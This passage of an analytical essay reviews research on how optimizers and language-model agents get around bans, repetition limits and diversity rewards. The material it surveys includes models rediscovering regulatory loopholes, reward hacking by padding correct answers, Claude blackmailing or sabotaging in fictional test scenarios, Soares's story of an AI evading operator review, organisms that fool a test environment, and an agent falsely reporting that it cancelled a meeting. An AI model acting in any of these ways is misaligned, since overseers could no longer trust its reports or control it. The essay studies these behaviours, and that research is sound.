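Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the whole argument. They built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and a way of scoring outcomes. One language model wrote plans, and another predicted each plan's outcome and scored it. After each round, the software turned every successful loophole into a written ban and added it to the prompt. A plan that broke a ban earned nothing. The researchers trained the first model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more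 of whatever earned a high reward.

For 32 of the settings, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61% of those loopholes without being instructed to look for them. When the researchers multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by as much as 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

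The researchers continued for 100 rounds in five settings, where the model found a total of 219 loopholes and the software added 198 bans. Each ban lowered the model's score by much more than 0.1. Most of the runs reached their best score early and then declined, and in four of the five the pass rate had dropped to zero by the last round. But many of the later, low-scoring plans kept the old mechanism and only changed their wording to fit the bans. Liu and colleagues attribute this to bans that described how an exploit earned points but didn't address what made it work. Because the institutions were simulated, the result shows that rules can fail this way, but not how often real ones would.

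In the experiment, an untrained copy of the model found only 43% of the historical loopholes when it received the growing list of bans. It found 54% when it made all its attempts at once and saw no new bans. If an optimizer's search is weak and doesn't improve, bans may remove acts faster than it can replace them.

### Learning what a patch was for

A ban would cover more cases if the system learned the reason for it. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They ban breaking blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong suggested giving the robot these bans as examples and having it work out what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases.

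He hoped this would work for much more varied lists. A system given "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any list of examples would be rich enough, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

The vases are invented, but a commenter on the post pointed to a real case. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower, but according to Lenat, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One loophole was scuttling a damaged ship so that it would not slow the fleet.

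Other commenters argued about whether learning from patches would work. One was hopeful because neural networks tend to fit the simplest pattern in their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another answered that this helps only when the simplest pattern is the one the designers want. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest pattern is that reward comes from the button, and a system that learned this would try to get the button pressed. A third thought the example unfair, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. Armstrong later called his piece "an old post that I don't really agree with any more".

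Current models seem to learn bans partly as concepts and partly as strings. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Replacing one suspicious word with a harmless-sounding synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Only a minority of the refusals therefore depended on that one word.

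Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested something close to Armstrong's idea at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would serve its goal, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked just as well, even though they barely resembled the test.

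The model learned less from examples of good behaviour alone than from examples with reasons. This supports Armstrong's aim but not his method, which relied on the system to infer the reasons. Anthropic now explains its rules to its models for this purpose, although it grants that specific rules make behaviour more predictable. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their method would prevent reward hacking (scoring well on the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage) when training rewards it. The nearest-unblocked argument is about that kind of training pressure.

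### Four causes of rephrasing

The five premises do not require an optimizer to understand a ban or want to evade it. At least four processes can produce a reworded act.

The simplest explanation is that the agent copies its earlier calls with small changes. A language model writes each call by continuing a text that contains its earlier calls, usually with some randomness in the choice of words, so the new call may resemble the last one without matching it. The agent that asked about John Schlesinger with and without the word "director" may have been doing only this.

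In blind search, the agent tries variations without knowing which will work, and some happen to get past the limit. The untrained model that used all its attempts at once in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked roughly this way, because it got no feedback between attempts.

Training makes accidental exploits common by rewarding them. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, reports that agents that were supposed to write code found existing solutions in the project's history, build folders, installation archives and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12% of attempts at one group of tasks but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training would therefore have reinforced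 copying far more often than its overall frequency suggests. The developers removed the leaks they had identified. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds much more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Selection can produce ways around a limit without a language model. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, the organisms, which couldn't plan, evolved to pause in the test environment and replicate normally outside it. Making the test harder to detect didn't solve the problem, but watching for the unwanted outcome itself and stopping it when it began worked in the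 end.

The last cause is deliberate planning, in which an agent works out what the limit checks and chooses a wording that will pass.

Call logs may look the same in all four cases, but an experimenter could tell the cases apart by removing the limit. An agent that copies with small changes would keep varying its wording at the same rate. An agent in a blind search would also keep trying variations, though it might now stop at the first one. A trained habit would persist until further training removed it, and a planner would no longer have a reason to reword. The experimenter could also change the limit and tell the agent about it, because only a planner should adjust on its first attempt.

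### Routing around a trained-in block

Planning and training can also combine so that an agent gets around a block without thinking about evasion. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, describes such a case in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to the people who run a laboratory. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought about deceiving them.

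The AI detects that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about the review because that would be a step towards deception. A progress monitor within the system registers only that some line of reasoning keeps stalling. It does what has worked on other stalled problems and translates this one into an abstract puzzle about a network, with the operators as points and their tendency to check as numbers. The block has never applied to such puzzles. Translated back, the solution is to avoid review by waiting for a particular weekday and sending the long request after a dozen or so short ones.

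No single step was deceptive, and each used a skill that the AI needs for other work. A designer could train the AI not to think about fooling its operators, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would make it much less capable. Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to reason this way. He claims that if avoiding review helps the AI reach its goal, a good general reasoner can discover that fact in many ways, and a block covers only some of them.

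Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the nearest unblocked strategy would be a translation into a network puzzle and not "something far more mundane". The question applies well to repetition limits, since reordering three words doesn't take that kind of ingenuity. If simple rewordings are available, an optimizer should find them long before it needs anything so abstract.

Another objection is that the AI might come to want honesty as much as it wants the experiments done. It would then use the same intelligence to notice when a plan was deceptive, and drop it. Soares allows for two solutions. One is to make it true that deception wouldn't help the AI, and the other is to understand its thinking well enough to stop it from ever combining its skills to deceive. A real desire for honesty would be a version of the first solution.

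It is unclear whether ordinary training can produce such a desire. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that it can't, because training responds only to the behavior it detects. When violations go unnoticed, a model that follows the rule only under observation earns more reward than one that always follows it. Such a model weighs the rule against the gain from breaking it, and a large enough gain can win out, whereas a person who accepts a norm doesn't count the gain as a reason to break it. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on reasons can do better, at least in situations like those they tested.

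### Naming acts or counting them

Under the five premises, adding bans one at a time fails as long as the optimizer can find another act with nearly the same score. Arbital concludes that designers should instead list the acts they allow and forbid everything else. The lookup that accepts only an invoice number works this way, but it also rules out some useful searches.

A cap on quantity works without a list of either kind. Suppose the scores in the invoice example add up over a run of 20 calls, and the agent can repeat any act that isn't banned. Sending the top search every time earns 200 points. If the designers ban that search by name, the agent sends the second-best one 20 times and earns 198. If they instead ban nothing and cut the run to 5 calls, the agent earns at most 50, however it rewords its searches.

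The optimizer will still look for acts that the cap doesn't count, such as handing work to a second agent with its own allowance. Because a cap counts acts regardless of what they do, it is useful mainly against harm that builds up with repetition, such as load on the archive. A budget of 20 calls would still have let the AI in Arbital's story give heroin to 20 people.

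## Rewards for variety that pay for superficial change

A repetition limit restricts acts that look the same, and some developers apply this idea in training by penalising repeated tool calls. Others reward a model for responses that look different. Like a limit, a reward for variety needs a way to tell whether two acts are the same, so rephrasing can exploit it too. If the invoice agent earned a point for each new query text, it could earn six points for one search by putting the words of "Marlow invoice 4471" in all six possible orders.

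A reward for variety also gives an agent a more direct incentive to rephrase than a limit does, because the rewording itself earns reward. Training therefore makes rewording more common even when it has no other use. Under a limit, an agent gains from rewording only if repeating the act helps with its task.

In the experiments below, a program measures variety during training and rewards it. They show what happens to such a measure when training optimizes for it. None involves an agent facing an explicit limit, so they don't show how often an agent would reword a blocked call.

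### The noisy TV

The oldest version of the problem comes from research on curiosity. An agent in a large maze may get no reward until it happens to find the way out, so it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore add a bonus for reaching something new. In an early method, a second program predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent got a larger bonus when the prediction was worse. A familiar corridor soon became predictable and stopped earning it a bonus, so the agent moved on.

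Random static on a television never becomes predictable. Every picture differs from all the earlier ones, so the bonus never runs out, and an agent that maximises it will stay in front of the screen. In the terms used for limits, each picture gets a new label, but none helps the agent learn the maze.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the bonus and the problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The first proposed solution was to reward only prediction errors that shrink over time, since errors about static never do. A method from 2017 was instead designed to ignore anything the agent couldn't affect, including a television that changed by itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test that got around this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action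 that changed the channel. It concludes that randomness can still be a problem for curious agents.

Another method, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random network and rewards the agent wherever the copy is poor. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent could watch static at any time, and watching it earned the highest bonuses, although the method's supporters had said that it avoided this problem. Adding a memory of earlier surprises reduced but didn't eliminate the agent's attraction to the static.

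In a later test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this bonus spent two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The agent with the bonus kept returning to the room even after it had found the goal. The television had a smaller effect on success rates, lowering them by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the other.

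*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls the problem open. It proposes rewarding learning progress, which is close to the solution from 1991. Such a reward depends on how much the agent's predictions improve, not on how new a picture looks.

### Padding a correct answer

Developers of language models reward variety for a different reason. Training that only maximises a quality score tends to narrow a model's responses. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way and asked it 100 times to recommend a city. It named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. Narrowing can also reduce accuracy in mathematics, where ten different attempts are more likely to include a correct one than ten near-copies.

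Their method, DQO, samples k responses y₁ to yₖ to each prompt x and turns each response into an embedding. It puts the similarity of every pair into a matrix L and computes the determinant, which is the squared volume that the embeddings span. Training then maximises the average of

Σ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det L − β KL

Here r is the reward for quality, α is the weight on variety, and the KL term measures how far the model has moved from its original version. For two responses whose embeddings have cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical responses and 1 when the embeddings are at right angles.

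In the city test, when the researchers rewarded the average distance between pairs, the model recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times out of 100, because two distant clusters are enough to make the average high. When they rewarded the determinant instead, the model named eleven cities, none more than 45 times.

In practice, DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of L, because the logarithm would otherwise fall towards minus infinity when two responses were nearly identical. It then gives each response a bonus for the volume it adds to its group. With four responses and α = 1, the bonus ranges from ln 1.25 = 0.22 for a response identical to the other three to ln 2 = 0.69 for one at right angles to them.

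The reward hacking appeared when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM-8K and measured quality only by whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones. The model correctly gave the total as 110, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it. The extra text couldn't lower the reward for correctness, but it changed the embedding, which covered the whole response.

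The researchers tried multiplying the variety term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then padded its answers with text that resembled the prompt. Asked about the length of Bobby's lunches and breaks over five days, it correctly answered 5 hours, then made up and answered a second problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

The padding disappeared when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model, a model trained to score the quality of responses. It scored the whole response, so irrelevant text lowered the score. With this change, the model trained with DQO solved 76.3% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 76.8% for a model trained without the variety term. In ten attempts, it solved 91.2% of problems at least once, compared with 87.9% for the other model.

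Chen and colleagues give examples of the padding but don't report how often it occurred. They also list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because training on mathematics usually relies on the simpler check. Using a reward model didn't protect quality in every setting. In a test on general instructions, they added only 0.1 to the diagonal, and a smaller addition gives variety more influence. The share of four-word runs that were unique rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

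### A ceiling, and payment only for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the simple answer check and restricted the bonus instead. Their method, DIVER, measures variety in surface form. One version averages 1 − BLEU between a response and the others in its group, where BLEU scores how many n-grams two texts share. The other uses the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response. Rewording raises the first measure without adding an idea, and writing the same equation differently could raise the second.

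The reward for a response is

r′ = r + λ · min(d, σ) · I

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the measured variety, and I is 1 only if the answer is correct. The ceiling σ is 0.65, and λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training. A correct answer therefore earns between 1 and 1.065, and a wrong one earns 0.

The bonus worked only when the researchers restricted it to correct answers. They tested this condition by also giving the bonus for all responses and for wrong ones only. In both cases, the model wrote much longer responses to collect more of the bonus, and its test scores dropped sharply. They then gave the bonus for all responses but added a penalty for length. The responses stopped growing, but accuracy was still poor, so the penalty had blocked one way of exploiting the bonus without removing the incentive to do so.

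Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof treats the bonus as a series of small rewards, one for each change in variety as the response grows. For tasks that end, the standard theorem requires such rewards to cancel out by the end. Here they add up to the variety of the finished response, so two equally correct answers can earn different totals. The ablations are therefore better evidence than the proof that the method is safe.

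Rewarding only correct answers wouldn't have stopped the padding on GSM-8K, because the padded answers were correct. The ceiling limits padding because a response with a measured variety of 0.65 gets no extra reward for more padding.

But the ceiling limits the bonus less than it seems to, because DIVER trains with GRPO, a common algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct, and two of those earn the full bonus while the other two earn none. After scaling, the correct responses score 1.06 with the bonus and 0.94 without it, and the wrong ones score −1, so correctness still accounts for most of the difference. If all eight are correct and half earn the full bonus, the scores are 1 and −1, however small λ is. On questions that the model already answers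 reliably, variety therefore provides the entire training signal.

Even so, the bonus seems to have helped. Across six mathematics benchmarks, DIVER averaged 42.3 with the BLEU measure and 43.0 with the formula-based measure, against 40.7 for similar training without a bonus.

### Reward bands that do not overlap

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained models on problems without giving them the answers. Their method, EVOL-RL, samples 64 responses and treats the most common final answer as correct. It then gives each response a novelty score

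u = 1 − (s + m)/2

where s is its average similarity to the responses on the same side of the vote, and m is its highest similarity to any other response. The method rescales u within each side to run from 0 to 1, and sets the rewards as follows:

- A response without a valid answer earns −1.
- A response that agrees with the majority earns 0.5 + 0.5u, which is between 0.5 and 1.
- A response that disagrees earns −1 + 0.5u, which is between −1 and −0.5.

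The least novel majority response thus scores one point higher than the most novel minority response. Novelty can change how responses rank within each group, but it can't raise a minority response above a majority one.

The researchers tested this by trying maximum bonuses other than 0.5. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH with one attempt, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts on AIME 2024, a hard school competition.

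| Maximum bonus | Gap between the bands | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 79.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 77.4% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | None | 59.6% | 24.0% |
| 2 | Bands overlap | 36.4% | 16.4% |

A moderate bonus helped a lot on the harder problems. Results began to decline while there was still a gap between the bands and were much worse once the bands met, so keeping the bands apart isn't enough if the bonus is too large.

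Zhou and colleagues also checked whether paraphrasing could earn the bonus. They had another model reword 300 solutions while keeping every step. The reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Measured as 1 minus similarity, a paraphrase was about half as far from the original as a different solution was (0.166 against 0.319). The researchers' conclusion that rewording moves a solution "only marginally" is therefore stronger than these figures justify.

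The rescaling makes this matter more, because even if every majority response uses the same method, the one with the most unusual wording still gets the full bonus. The test also used a model told to polish the text, not one trained to raise its novelty score.

Some of the added variety was real, though. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged that 22.2% used different approaches after training, up from 11.1% before. These figures come from only 51 and 25 pairs.

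### A quality gate with penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes its title from a test in which a model trained with its method, MoDA, named 40 different shades of blue in 100 responses. The original model named 18. MoDA prompts one model under six numbered roles and pays each response for differing from the nearest of the other five:

reward = quality + 100 · g · d + penalties

The distance d is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity to the nearest response. The gate g is 1 if a reward model scores the response at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for each prompt, the method scores five responses from the untrained model and takes the lowest score plus α times the difference between the highest and the average. With scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α = 0.5, the threshold would be 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. The gate can therefore admit responses that score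 below the untrained model's average.

The penalties apply to responses that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted, including any that mention their role number. These faults can all change a response's embedding without improving its content.

The next table compares MoDA with simpler rewards. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and variety is the average embedding distance between responses to open-ended prompts.

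| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Variety only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × variety | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × variety | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × variety | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The models with the highest variety scores got almost everything wrong when they used the roles. MoDA also gives variety a weight of 100, but its gate withholds the variety reward from poor responses. Its accuracy with roles was 71.6%, compared with 5.4%.

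The penalties also mattered for at least some models. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so often that the researchers raised the weight of the language penalty at least a hundredfold. It also learned to open its responses with needless preambles, because the reward model used for the gate gave higher scores to long text. Removing the preambles afterwards raised its quality score on one benchmark from 2.74 to 3.30.

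Other methods also make the reward for variety depend on quality. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, multiplies a sample's training signal by its distance from the nearest other sample, but only if the signal is already positive. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) rewrites training examples and counts variety only among rewrites that still fit the task. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also changes how variety is measured, by training a model to judge whether two responses differ in more than wording.

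### Matching and budgeting within a reward

The measure of difference in these rewards serves the same purpose as the key in a repetition limit, and the ceiling acts as a coarse budget by capping the reward for variety. A simple repetition limit has no equivalent of the quality check, which tests whether a response accomplished its task.

| Method | How it matches responses | Most that variety can add | Condition for payment |
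|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | Shared n-grams or formulas | 0.065 | Correct final answer |
| EVOL-RL | Embeddings | 0.5 | Valid numeric answer |
| MoDA | Nearest embedding | 100 in theory | Quality score above the threshold |

DIVER uses the crudest text matching but has the tightest cap on its variety reward, so rewording can add only a little to the reward. MoDA has almost no cap and depends on its gate instead.

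A harness can copy the ceiling, which doesn't depend on results, but it can't easily copy the gate, because it has to allow or block a tool call before the result is available.

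## What language-model agents do when exact repeats are blocked

The rewards in the last section encouraged variety but didn't prevent repeats. Two studies from 2026 blocked exact repeats and recorded how small models responded. In one, the model couldn't write a call that had already failed, so it had to write something different. In the other, the model could still write the same call again, but the harness didn't run duplicates.

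### A ban on failed calls

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave 24 office tasks to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had twelve simulated tools for jobs such as writing files and sending messages, and it could take up to six steps per task. It always chose its most likely next token, so each set-up produced one run per task.

Most harnesses keep a failed call and its error message in the transcript, on the assumption that the model will learn from the error. With this setup, the model solved 42% of the tasks, and 31% of its failed calls were exact copies of calls that had already failed in the same run.

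Gumaan then changed the decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Whenever the model had written all but the last token of a previously failed call, the decoder blocked that last token. Banning the first token instead would also have blocked corrected calls, which usually begin the same way.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
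|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error stayed in the transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure replaced the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| The harness deleted the call and the error | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Call and error stayed, and the decoder banned the call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| A description replaced the call, and the decoder banned it | 7% | 4% | 33% |

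The ban cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% of failed calls, but the model solved no more tasks than before. It also wrote about as much text, 69 tokens per run against 67. It made fewer identical calls but replaced them with other calls that didn't help. Another problem was that in 18% of its actions, the model wrote a sentence where the harness required a call. For instance, it said it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

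With the instruction, the model solved four more of the 24 tasks, but the change in repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the extra successes.

Repeats still occurred in three of the 24 runs despite the ban. The decoder compares tokens, but Gumaan counted repeats in the finished text, and a model can sometimes produce the same text from different tokens. A cap of 32 tokens per call also cut some calls short. Every remaining repeat was a string the harness couldn't read as a valid call.

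### Why small models copy a failed call

Gumaan also measured how a failure changes the probability that a model will write the same call again. The test covered six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For each item, Gumaan took a partly finished task, added a wrong call and its error message to the transcript, and calculated

G = log P(call before the attempt) − log P(call after the failure)

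G was negative for all six models, whereas it would be positive if models learned from errors the way harness designers assume. It averaged −17.38, or about −1.03 per token, which means that each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. Among four fixed options (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls), the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

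After a failed call, the transcript contained both the text of the call and an error message. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that only acknowledged the call. The same call became almost as likely as it had with the error message. The call's text accounted for 83% of the average increase in likelihood across the six models, and for 71% in the model that ran the office tasks.

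Other changes to the transcript gave consistent results. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the right argument had no measurable effect on how often the agent repeated the failed call. Quoting the call a second time inside the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, and a second identical failure made it much more likely. Replacing the call with a short description removed most of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the description's wording wasn't the reason.

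The models did respond somewhat to error messages. In a second test, where three of them repaired short Python programs, the error report made them slightly less likely to output the faulty program. Having the program's text in the transcript had a far larger effect.

This finding may not apply widely, because Gumaan made the wrong calls by altering correct ones, for example writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`. The models would rarely have written these calls themselves, so the calls' probability was already low and could not fall much. In the office tasks, the model had chosen the failed calls itself, and deleting them from the transcript raised repetition from 31% to 80%. Deleting a failed call returned the model to the same situation in which it had chosen that call, so it often chose it again.

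Chen and colleagues found in *DeLoop* that a record of earlier calls also reduced repetition in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. At 300 points in its runs, they sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

In another test, the researchers went back to points where the model had looped and added a note that it had proposed the call but not run it. The model wrote the call about as often with the note as without it (73.9% against 73.7%). When the note also gave the result the call would return, the rate fell to 29.0%, so the result affected this model far more than the text of the call did.

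### What Gumaan's measure of rewording can detect

Gumaan anticipated that a model might get around the ban by rewording its calls, and so also counted repeats after reducing each call to a canonical form, by parsing it and sorting its named arguments. This count gave the same repeat rate as the exact count in every set-up. Gumaan concludes that the model "writes genuinely different calls" under the ban.

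One of the printed runs points the other way. The task was to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. The conversion worked, and the model then tried this:

`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

The call failed. Without the ban, the model sent it four more times and ran out of steps. With the ban, it sent the same call four more times with an extra argument named `error`, containing pieces of the error message it had just received. None of these calls wrote the file. Later in the paper, Gumaan describes this run as repetition displaced into paraphrase and says the second count is the safeguard against missing such cases.

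The second count can't detect this case. It treats two calls as equal if they have the same tool, argument names and values after the arguments are put in order. The original call has two arguments and the new ones have three, so their canonical forms differ. The count would match calls that differ only in argument order, spacing or quotation marks, but not calls with an added argument or a slightly altered value.

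The matching rates therefore show only that the model didn't evade the ban by reordering arguments or changing the layout. They don't show how many of the "different" calls were the old call with something added. The 12% figure for runs that ended in a loop has the same weakness, because a run counts as a loop only if it repeats an action.

A better canonical form would have caught this example, because the tool defines no argument named `error` and a program could drop it before comparing calls. But when Gumaan used the ban and also replaced the failed call with a description, the model wrote the value as an expression instead. It wrote `str(54.6806).replace('.', ',')`, then added a second `.replace`, and those calls failed too. A better canonical form would not have caught these, because a program would have to work out what the expressions do or compare their results to recognise them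 as the same attempt.

The ban's design probably explains why both additions came at the end of the old text. The decoder blocks only the last token of a repeat, and by then the model has already written the rest of the failed call. The easiest way to continue is to add something before the closing bracket. This is quite literally the nearest permitted act, and the model can do it without understanding the ban. Of the four causes of rephrasing described earlier, copying with small changes fits best, since the added argument is itself copied from the transcript.

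This task is the most extreme of the 24. Gumaan printed it because it had the most exact repeats without the ban. When the model was instead instructed not to repeat itself on the same task, it tried to read a file, delete it and list its folder, all without success, then listed another folder twice. It had abandoned the failed call but tried unrelated ones, including the attempted deletion. Gumaan warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls may do more damage than one that is stuck, at least where calls have side effects.

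### A harness that refuses duplicates

Chen and colleagues put their limit in the harness, where most real repetition limits are. They tested Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into puzzles an agent solves through tool calls. The harness replaced older steps with a summary whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. This raised the share of tasks in which the model looped from 29.0% with its full history to 57.3% with summaries.

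The blocker compared each call with every earlier call in the run, ignoring spacing and the order of arguments. If it found a match, it blocked the call and returned the earlier result with a warning. In the table, a proposed repeat is any call the model wrote that it had already run. The last two rows show the effect of the training described below.

| Set-up | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Proposed repeats per task | Tasks where a loop ran | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
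|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 69.8% | 5.29 | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 4.77 | 5.7% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| Training | 13.6% | 0.38 | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| Training and blocker | 13.7% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The blocker stopped nearly all loops from running, but the model still proposed repeats in about as many tasks as before. It also took about as many steps and solved about as many tasks. The blocker didn't reduce the model's computing, because the model still wrote out every refused call. It used 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without.

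When the blocker refused a call, the model usually sent the same call again. Exact repeats fell only from 5.29 to 4.77 per task, though the second figure comes from a single run of the blocker. They would have fallen much further if the model had mainly reworded its refused calls. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model reworded calls with the blocker on, so the drop of about half a call per task may or may not reflect rewording.

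The contrast with Gumaan's ban makes sense, because a decoder that rules out the last token forces the model to write something else, while a harness that returns the earlier result gives the model almost what it would have got by running the call again. If the model doesn't use the information it already has, the warning is its only new reason to change course.

The tools in CodeGym may also have offered few ways to reword a call. In the server puzzle described earlier, a search takes a starting row and a starting column. The blocker already ignores the order of the two numbers, and any other change starts the search somewhere else. An archive with free-text search offers many more ways to make the same request, so the invoice agent might reword more often than Qwen3-8B did here.

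A blocker of this kind can also do harm. In the runs without it, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new. The blocker would have refused those calls and returned an out-of-date result. It didn't lower the success rate in this test, but the model fails three tasks out of four, which left limited room for a drop.

### Near-duplicates and success

Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates in the runs without a blocker. They define these as calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the result was identical or the arguments changed only slightly. With the full history, 46.7% of the model's actions were near-duplicates, compared with 6.6% that were exact loops. At least one near-duplicate occurred in 75.7% of tasks.

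The model failed less often on tasks that contained a near-duplicate. The odds ratio for failure was 0.68, which, given the overall success rate, corresponds to failure in roughly 66% of tasks with a near-duplicate and 74% of tasks without one. The model failed more often on tasks that contained an exact loop, with an odds ratio of 1.62.

This doesn't show that rephrasing helps. The definition of a near-duplicate also covers legitimate exploration, such as an agent searching a grid row by row with calls that differ by one number. Both the invoice agent's search for 4472 after 4471 and its reordering of "Marlow invoice 4471" would count. Most near-duplicates in these runs were probably ordinary work. Blocking all of them would have stopped nearly half of the model's actions and affected a larger share of the solved tasks than of the failed ones.

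Chen and colleagues found that a rarer pattern, in which an agent switched from one set of arguments to another and straight back again, was a better predictor of failure. It occurred in only 3.3% of tasks, but its odds ratio for failure was 3.10. A limit of two calls per exact query would allow this sequence.

Summaries raised the share of exact loops from 6.6% to 24.8% of actions, while the share of near-duplicates fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Forgetting led to exact repeats, as one would expect if a model makes the same choice again when it no longer has a record of the first one.

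### Training a model out of its loops

The method that gives *DeLoop* its name changes the model so that it proposes fewer repeats in the first place. It collects examples from the model's own runs in three steps:

1. A program finds a looping action, meaning a repeated call that returned the same result.
2. It looks further along the same run for the first action that is neither that call nor another looping action.
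3. It stores the two actions as a pair, together with the history just before the loop. The looping action is the rejected response, and the later action is the preferred one.

In the server puzzle, the repeated search becomes the rejected action and marking the server as visited becomes the preferred one. The program can form these pairs whether or not the run succeeded, and 82.6% of them came from failed runs.

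The researchers then trained the model on 8,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model to prefer one response to another. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, β is a constant set to 0.05, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

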